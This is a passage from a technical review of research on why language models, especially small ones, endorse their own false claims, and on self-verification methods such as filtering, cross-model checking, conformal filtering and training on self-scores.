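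The 8B model was more accurate than the smallest model after both supported and unsupported claims. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the 8B model. Multiplying these rates by Chakrabarti's ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable depends on the ratio of the second rate to the first, which could not have exceeded 1.35 in the smallest model because a rate of 74% can't rise above 100%.

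The same problem affects the comparison between the beginning and end of an answer. On a set of long factual questions, the estimated error rate rose over the course of an answer by 14% of its initial value in the 0.6B model and by 153% in the 32B model. But the rate rose from 63% to about 72% in the 0.6B model and from 11% to about 28% in the 32B model.

The semantic entropy measurements are more relevant to endorsement scores. Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those directly after it.

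| Qwen3 model | Entropy of first unsupported claim | Entropy of those that follow | Number of first claims | Number that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

At every model size, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for the claims that followed an error, so a detector based on it would be more likely to miss them. The small models made far more of these follow-on errors. The 8B model's errors had lower entropy, but that alone doesn't make them harder to detect, because its true claims probably had lower entropy too. Chakrabarti gives no figures for true claims in this comparison.

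### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a slight change to the prompt led a model to answer such a question wrongly with high certainty.

To test whether the model knew an answer, they asked each question in a plain format with three worked examples. The model answered once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5, and they counted it as knowing the answer only if all six attempts matched the reference. They then put the question in a different context. In one version, the writer sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

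The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested the knowledge check itself. It used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push it towards truthful answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly correct errors on questions the model can already answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of those errors, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although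 steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

The follow-up also used more natural prompts, including polite requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when asked plainly, but placed it in the Pacific when told to be factual and precise. Across all the prompts, the models wrongly answered 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times.

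With the natural prompts, the models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. These high-certainty errors were a small share of all answers. For Mistral 7B, 31% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, counted as known. The model answered about 9% of those incorrectly, and about 40% of these errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors of this type affected roughly 1% of the whole set.

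Asking the same question in several ways should expose some of these errors, because the model answers at least one version correctly, but the confident errors are also the most persistent. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors produced by pairs of prompt styles. The sets of confident errors overlapped by 13% to 41% on average, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

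Chat training seems to make this problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the chat version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

The evidence on size comes from one pair of models, Gemma 2 with 9B and 27B parameters. The 27B model's certainty in its errors was about the same as the 9B model's or slightly higher, so the problem doesn't appear to be worse in small models. The comparison covers only certainty, so it doesn't establish which model made more errors on questions it could answer.

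### Favouring one's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the chat template attributes it to the assistant (the model itself) rather than to the user. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and put each of the four options in turn in either the user's message or the assistant's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct, using a percentage, one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or P(True).

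All six open models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The table shows the differences for the smaller and larger model in each family.

| Family | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 13.4 and 11.0 | 8.1 and 1.5 | 23.7 and 2.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 30B | 16.4 and 7.0 | 19.5 and 35.4 | 41.6 and 46.1 |
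| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 31.2 and 15.8 | 12.1 and 32.1 | 27.3 and 19.8 |

With P(True), the smaller model had the larger bias in all three families. With stated confidence, the effect of size depended on the family. The bias almost disappeared in the 70B Llama model, grew with size in Qwen3, and moved in opposite directions for percentages and phrases in Gemma 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had the bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

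The experiment isolates the effect of the label because the answer stays the same. But the models hadn't chosen most of the answers labelled as theirs. Three of the four options were wrong, and the models would probably never have given many of these wrong answers. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", so the label's position may not explain the whole difference.

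The bias raised confidence in both right and wrong options. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and from 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore improves calibration. It is less clear whether this also improves discrimination, since the paper doesn't report AUROC.

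A model can also favour its own errors when they aren't labelled as its own. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models that can read images answered questions about medical scans and tissue samples. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them.

Across more than 122,000 judgements, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors by other models. The odds ratios were 2.3 for Lingshu 7B, 2.4 for Phi-4 Multimodal, 3.2 for Qwen3-VL 8B, 4.4 for HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, 5.4 for Gemma 4 E4B and 8.5 for MedGemma 4B. These ratios adjust for differences in how often models accept answers in general and in how easy their errors are to accept. A model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and about 93% at 8.5.

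It is partly unsurprising that a model accepts its own wrong answer, since it has already preferred that answer to the alternatives. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. The same misreading of the image could therefore lead the model both to make the error and to accept it. In a separate test, the models also favoured their own right answers, but their preference for their wrong ones was about seven percentage points stronger.

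The study can't establish an effect of size because all six models are small (roughly 4B to 8B parameters). The two highest ratios belong to 4B models, but both models are from Google's Gemma line, which could explain the similarity. False acceptance was also much more common on medical images than on general ones, so these ratios may not apply to claims in a biography.

### Common misconceptions

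TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths cover subjects such as health, law and politics. *HalluLens* (2025), a review and test of model errors, notes that the original study found larger models to be less truthful. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites one comparison in which GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo (125 million). A likely reason is that a model can repeat only myths it has learned, and the larger model had learned more of them.

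*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows that very small models can prefer a falsehood when it is common in their training text. The models were trained on maths text that mixed a correct system with a false but coherent one. When 60% of the text followed the false system, the models preferred it in 72% of test pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors did less damage than consistent ones. A model with 12 million parameters solved 46.7% of problems after training on text with random errors, but only 31.7% when the errors followed a consistent rule.

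Shen and Phalod each later found the opposite trend on TruthfulQA, with larger Qwen2.5 chat models being more accurate. These studies used multiple-choice questions and newer models, so they don't repeat the original experiment at larger sizes. Newer models may also have seen the questions during training, since TruthfulQA is public and widely used. *HalluLens* warns that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

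Chat training is one plausible reason for the reversal, since GPT-J and GPT-Neo were base models. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces errors copied from the training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A larger model may have learned both the myth and its correction, and chat training may teach it to give the correction. No experiment described here varied size and chat training separately on these questions.

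In Phalod's experiment, P(True) also ranked answers on this test less well in the smaller Qwen model than in the larger one. For chat models, the evidence that small models are affected more is therefore strongest for this cause, although part of the difference in ranking depended on the prompt.

### Why weak models endorse wrong facts

Only a few of these experiments changed a possible cause and measured the effect. They show that labelling an answer as the assistant's raises confidence in it, that reasoning makes Qwen3's wrong answers more alike, and that very small models learn a coherent falsehood when it is common enough in their training text. The causes of the other results are less certain. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases introduced during fine-tuning, but they tested neither. Jin and colleagues leave open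 whether models accept their own errors because of shared blind spots, answer style or something else.

None of this work tested the Llama 2 models, so any explanation for the 7B model's highly scored false claims is conjecture. Repeated errors are an obvious possible cause, but they don't easily explain why the 7B model did worse than the 70B one, because self-consistent errors were about as common at every size in the Qwen and Llama 3 models. The pattern might be different in the Llama 2 experiment, because biographies contain many obscure details and the experiment used a higher temperature.

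The assistant label is also unlikely to be the cause, because agreement scores don't normally involve asking a model about an answer it has just given. The 7B model could still have favoured its own errors because they seemed plausible to it, as the medical models may have done. That would be a form of weak checking, and it fits the available evidence better than a greater tendency to repeat mistakes.

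Researchers could test this by reading the other nine biographies for each false claim with a perfect score. If the claim appears in all nine, the model has repeated an error. If it is missing from several, the checker has endorsed a claim the biographies don't support. Comparing these two counts for the 7B and 70B models would show which problem becomes less common with size.

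## Trials of self-verification methods

An endorsement score is useful in practice only if acting on it makes answers more accurate. Self-verification methods use a model's own judgements to select, filter or rewrite its answers, or to train it further. Results for small models are mixed. Regeneration raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B's biographies by 14.5 points, but most of the claims the model rewrote with ConFix got worse. Success seems to depend largely on whether a method can leave out a doubtful claim or has to find the right answer.

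### The gain from filtering answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. They call this gain the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. The researchers then discarded the answers with low scores and measured the gap, which is the resulting change in accuracy. If half of a model's answers to a question are right, and 60% of those kept are right, the gap is 10 points. A model that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 5 points, so the researchers also report a relative gap. To calculate it, they divide the gap on each question by the share of wrong answers to that question, then average over all questions. In the example above, the relative gap is 20%.

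The researchers used base models to exclude the effects of chat training from the comparison. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where the models reasoned in writing and then scored each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
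| Qwen2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, while the plain gap showed no clear trend. The pattern was less reliable in chat models. It held for the Llama 2 chat models, of which there were only three, but not for the Qwen1.5 or Qwen2.5 chat models.

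Song and colleagues also write that, with nearly all checking methods, the smallest models had no positive gap, naming Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen1.5 0.5B. Small models gained little from judging their answers in writing, but when the score was the probability of the word "Correct", a measure similar to P(True), Qwen2 0.5B gained 4.6 points and Llama 2 7B gained 2.3 points at the best cut-off.

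On factual questions, the gap almost disappeared at every size. Qwen2's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 6.5% for the 0.5B model to 41.5% for the 72B model, but filtering didn't raise any Qwen2 model's accuracy by even one point, and it lowered the accuracy of most Qwen1.5 models. The researchers hypothesize that a right answer depends only on whether the model learned the fact in training, so checking adds little. They tested only the "Correct" probability on these questions, so agreement scores might still improve accuracy.

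Scores with a gap of zero can still contain information. The gap compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't measure how well the scores separate hard questions from easy ones. The score that Xia and colleagues simulated depended only on the question's difficulty. Its AUROC was 0.83, but its gap would be exactly zero.

With Llama 2, regeneration made the biographies much more accurate but raised the share of TriviaQA responses containing the right answer by only about a point. This is partly because a biography can leave out the birthplace and mention the profession instead, while a reply to "Where was she born?" has to name a place or decline.

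### Judging a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the term "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity:

gap = accuracy at judging supplied answers − accuracy at producing the answer

A model that recalls 30% of a set of facts and correctly judges 70% of the statements about them has a gap of 40 points by this definition. But it may gain nothing from filtering its own answers if it accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

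To find out how training produces this gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, because nobody knows how often a real fact appears in a model's training text. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained eight open models on them: a smaller one (3B to 4B parameters) and a larger one (11B to 14B) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. During training, they tested whether each model could state the fact, accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

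All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. Recall usually caught up with more training, and sooner in larger models, but in Phi-4-mini (3.8B) it lagged behind judgment throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed. The ability to judge declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

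A third experiment replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models switched to stating the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model that has learned a correction may therefore still endorse the mistake when asked about it directly.

Davidson and colleagues looked for similar patterns in commercial models, using facts that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 index, scores of NBA games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They created the false statements by changing the numbers slightly. The table shows averages over the three subjects at low reasoning effort.

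| Model | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | False statements not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% |

OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, but within each family the smaller tiers accepted more false statements. All the models judged the same kinds of supplied statements, so the difference can't be due to larger models making subtler errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that smaller models are worse at rejecting false claims, though the companies also trained the smaller tiers partly on larger models' output.

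The researchers report that the gap widens in smaller models, from 28 points for GPT-5.4 to 39 for GPT-5.4 nano. This doesn't mean the smaller model has more to gain from checking, because they didn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that recalled nothing and judged by coin flip would have a gap of 50 points. GPT-5.4 nano's judgements were right only 39% of the time.

More reasoning didn't improve recall, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of the true statements and 57% of the false ones. No model declined to judge a statement. GPT-5.4 nano refused most requests to recall the more obscure facts, but it always gave a verdict when given an answer to judge.

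A model's judgments can still help when the candidate answers come from another source. For NBA games around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Given one correct and one false score for the same game, it should accept only the correct one in about 70% of cases and only the false one in about 2%, assuming its two verdicts are independent. A filter can select a correct answer only if the model generates one, and Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could filter their own answers.

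### Twenty-one models as checkers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5B to 72B parameters. Each model judged its own answers, answers from its own model family and answers from other families, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Their main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. It depends on three rates. Let a be the accuracy of the answers, t the share of right answers the checker accepts, and e the share of wrong answers it accepts:

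accuracy of accepted answers = (a × t) ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × e)

Suppose 60% of the answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of those. Accuracy among the accepted answers rises to 69% if the checker also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, and to 82% if it accepts only 30% of them. Improving a checker's ability to accept right answers may therefore help little if it still accepts many wrong ones.

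The formula pools all questions, so a checker that only recognises easy questions can also show a gain. The researchers tested the formula against resampling, in which a model answers up to ten times, stopping when the checker accepts an answer. Across 144 writer-checker pairs, the predicted and actual gains correlated well, and more strongly with more attempts.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from having another model in the same family check them, and most from a checker in a different family. More accurate models didn't gain more from checking themselves. Larger checkers rejected fewer correct answers, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers didn't reliably fall with size and often rose.

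This is consistent with the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, because a larger model that checks its own answers has to catch its own errors, which are harder to detect than a smaller model's. That may not be the whole explanation, however. Lu and colleagues measured how similar models' written solutions were and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

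Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families, gained almost nothing from checking themselves, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained a little. One possible reason is that the strong models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older families. A search for phrases can't establish that the earlier check removes the later gain.

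Five of the nine question sets cover maths, logic puzzles and matrix multiplication rather than facts. The other four use multiple-choice questions to test common sense, graduate-level science, and academic knowledge in the sciences and social sciences. None requires a model to recall an obscure date or name in its own words. The results by model size are averages over all nine sets, and gains were smaller on the four knowledge sets than on maths and logic puzzles. Self-checking could therefore help less with biographies than these averages suggest, unless the method can leave claims out.

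### Comparing answers across models

A checker from another model family does better partly because it tends to make different mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use those differences in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They collect answers from several models and measure how similar the answers are in meaning, without asking any model to judge them. Unlike the cross-model probe, this method requires no access to a model's activations and no labelled examples.

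The method starts from two quantities: how much a model's own answers vary (1 minus their average similarity), and how much less similar they are to other models' answers than to one another. If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to other models' answers, the quantities are 0.05 and 0.55. Their sum, 0.60, is 1 minus the similarity to other models' answers. When a model repeats one wrong answer, only the second quantity shows uncertainty.

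The researchers tested five chat models with 7B to 9B parameters on ten sets of tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. Among the 5% of answers that were most consistent across a model's own samples, wrong answers differed clearly more from other models' answers than right ones did.

The new score ranked answers better on average on all ten sets, with AUROC gains of up to 0.15. On SimpleQA's factual questions, it also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the improvements for the small models on four sets of questions. For AURC, lower is better.

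| Question set | Accuracy on the most certain 80%, own samples | The same, across models | AURC, own samples | AURC, across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| Natural Questions | 57.2% | 57.5% | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 73.0% | 0.220 | 0.195 |

A user who wants answers to 80% of the questions gains at most three points, and loses two on TruthfulQA. AURC improved much more, so most of the benefit must go to users who accept fewer answers and keep only the more certain ones.

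Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works best when a question has one right answer that every model would phrase in much the same way. If many different answers are acceptable, models can disagree without any of them being wrong. The researchers compared whole answers, so two accurate biographies that mention different facts might look like a disagreement. Splitting answers into claims before comparing them could avoid this, but the researchers didn't test it.

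The method also fails when models share an error, which may partly explain the weak result on popular misconceptions. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false NBA score 17% of the time, more than twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

### Filtering claims to meet an error limit

Unlike these methods, conformal filtering lets a user limit the share of answers that still contain false claims. It uses answers that someone has already checked to choose a cut-off score, then removes claims that score below it. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, apply it to long answers from small chat models. If the user sets a target of 80%, the filter removes enough claims that at least 80% of answers have no false claims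 left.

Suppose a researcher has checked every claim in 99 answers. For each answer, they record the highest score given to a false claim. They sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 80th as the cut-off. From a new answer, the filter then keeps only the claims that score above this cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of the highest-scoring false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of falling in the lowest 80 places. In that case, the filter removes that claim and all the other false claims in the answer, because they score lower.

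This argument holds for a model of any size, even if the scores are uncalibrated or uninformative. It does require exchangeability, meaning the new question must be like a random draw from the same pool as the checked ones. A filter set on biographies therefore guarantees nothing about medical questions. The guarantee also depends on the fact-check. In this study, GPT-4o labelled the claims, and a human review covered only 40 of them.

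The guarantee also does not apply to each type of question separately. With one cut-off for eight subjects and a target of 80%, Gemma 3 12B's filtered answers were free of false claims 88% of the time for films but only 65% for artworks. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from the question how strict the filter should be, which brought the rates for all eight subjects to between 78% and 81%.

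At the 80% target, the adaptive filter removed 82% of Mistral 7B's correct claims and 81% of Gemma 3 12B's. The remaining answers were very short, averaging 3.7 claims for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma. The target is demanding because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. The thresholds Shen certified for short answers limited the error rate among accepted answers, which is easier to do.

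A weak score doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the filter delete more claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues used a score based on token probabilities. An agreement score could cause a problem because false claims can reach the maximum score. If 20 of the 99 checked answers contain a false claim with a score of 1.0, the cut-off is 1.0 and the filter deletes every claim in every new answer. The guarantee still holds, since an empty answer contains no errors. A model like Llama 2 7B, which gave high scores to some false claims, could easily have this problem.

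### Training a model on its own scores

Developers can also use the scores during training, so that the model writes more accurate answers without any checking later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) turned each claim in a draft into a question and had a 7B Llama model answer it 20 times. They scored the claim by squaring each answer's share of the responses and adding the squares. If 70% of the answers give 1955 as a birth year and 30% give 1953, the score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For each pair of drafts, they used the one with the higher average score as the preferred example in direct preference optimization.

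The biographies of the violinist from Graz all place her birth in Vienna. The question about her birthplace gets this same wrong answer 20 times, so it scores 1.0. If the model names her teacher correctly in 12 answers and names the same wrong person in the other 8, that question scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A draft that gives her birthplace therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical draft that gives her teacher. Training then teaches the model to mention her birthplace more often, usually as "Vienna".

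*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead used P(True), which scores the claim itself. Because the procedure doesn't check claims against an outside source, it can reinforce the model's errors. Suppose someone was born in Graz, but the model gives "born in Vienna" a score of 0.95 and "born in Graz" 0.10. A draft that says Vienna will then rank above an otherwise identical draft that says Graz, and training will make the model more likely to repeat the error and less likely to give the correct answer.

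They tested several kinds of score on two 7B Llama models. The table shows the results for biographies by Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Factual accuracy | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.5% | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| P(True) | 42.7% | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Answer frequency, as in Tian and colleagues | 42.7% | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| P(True) from a specially trained checker | 46.5% | 12.1 | 14.4 |

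Training on plain P(True) improved this model by about two points and the original Llama 7B by less than one. The specially trained checker gained more, but the researchers had trained it on answers to about 82,000 questions, labelled right or wrong by comparison with reference answers, so its scores didn't depend only on what the model already knew. Two of the methods also made the biographies longer, so the number of false claims rose even as accuracy improved.

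Zhang and colleagues got the answer-frequency result by rerunning the method themselves, and they note that they used far fewer training questions than the original study. Tian and colleagues reported larger gains, but their best results by far came from scoring drafts against Wikipedia. In both studies, outside information helped more than the model's own scores.

Repeating the process doesn't seem to help for long. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models with 7B to 72B parameters on their own accepted answers to maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The models also became less likely to find the right answer at least once in a large number of attempts, apparently because they had settled on wrong answers that the checker accepted. This loss did not occur when the researchers filtered the 7B model's answers with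 the true solutions, but it did when they used the 72B model, a stronger checker that still makes mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether larger models gain more from training on their own scores, but they expected so because larger models had been better at judging their own answers in 2022.

### Choosing a method for a small model

Having a 7B model double-check a short factual answer without an outside source is unlikely to help much. If the model hasn't learned a birthplace, a second question rarely produces it, and the model may well endorse its first guess. Agreement between samples is more useful for deciding when to decline to answer or look something up.

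Regeneration is the better choice for a biography or another long answer if the model gets a fair share of the details right in most samples. It can remove a good part of the errors, but it takes many times the computation of an ordinary answer and won't remove mistakes that recur in every sample. Having a model this small rewrite its doubtful claims is riskier than dropping them.

When there is already enough computation for about ten samples, adding a few models of similar size from other companies improves the check with little extra computation. It can expose some errors that one model always repeats, though not those that all the models have learned. A larger model is usually a better checker, and reading an answer once takes much less computation than writing ten.

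Conformal filtering suits users who ask many questions of the same kind and can have a few hundred answers checked first. It can provide a guarantee with a small model, but users should expect only a handful of claims per answer, and it requires checking new examples whenever the subject or the model changes. Users who can train the model would do better to base the training scores on those checked answers than on the model's assessment of its own claims. After training, they should measure the number of false claims per answer as well as the percentage of claims that are true.
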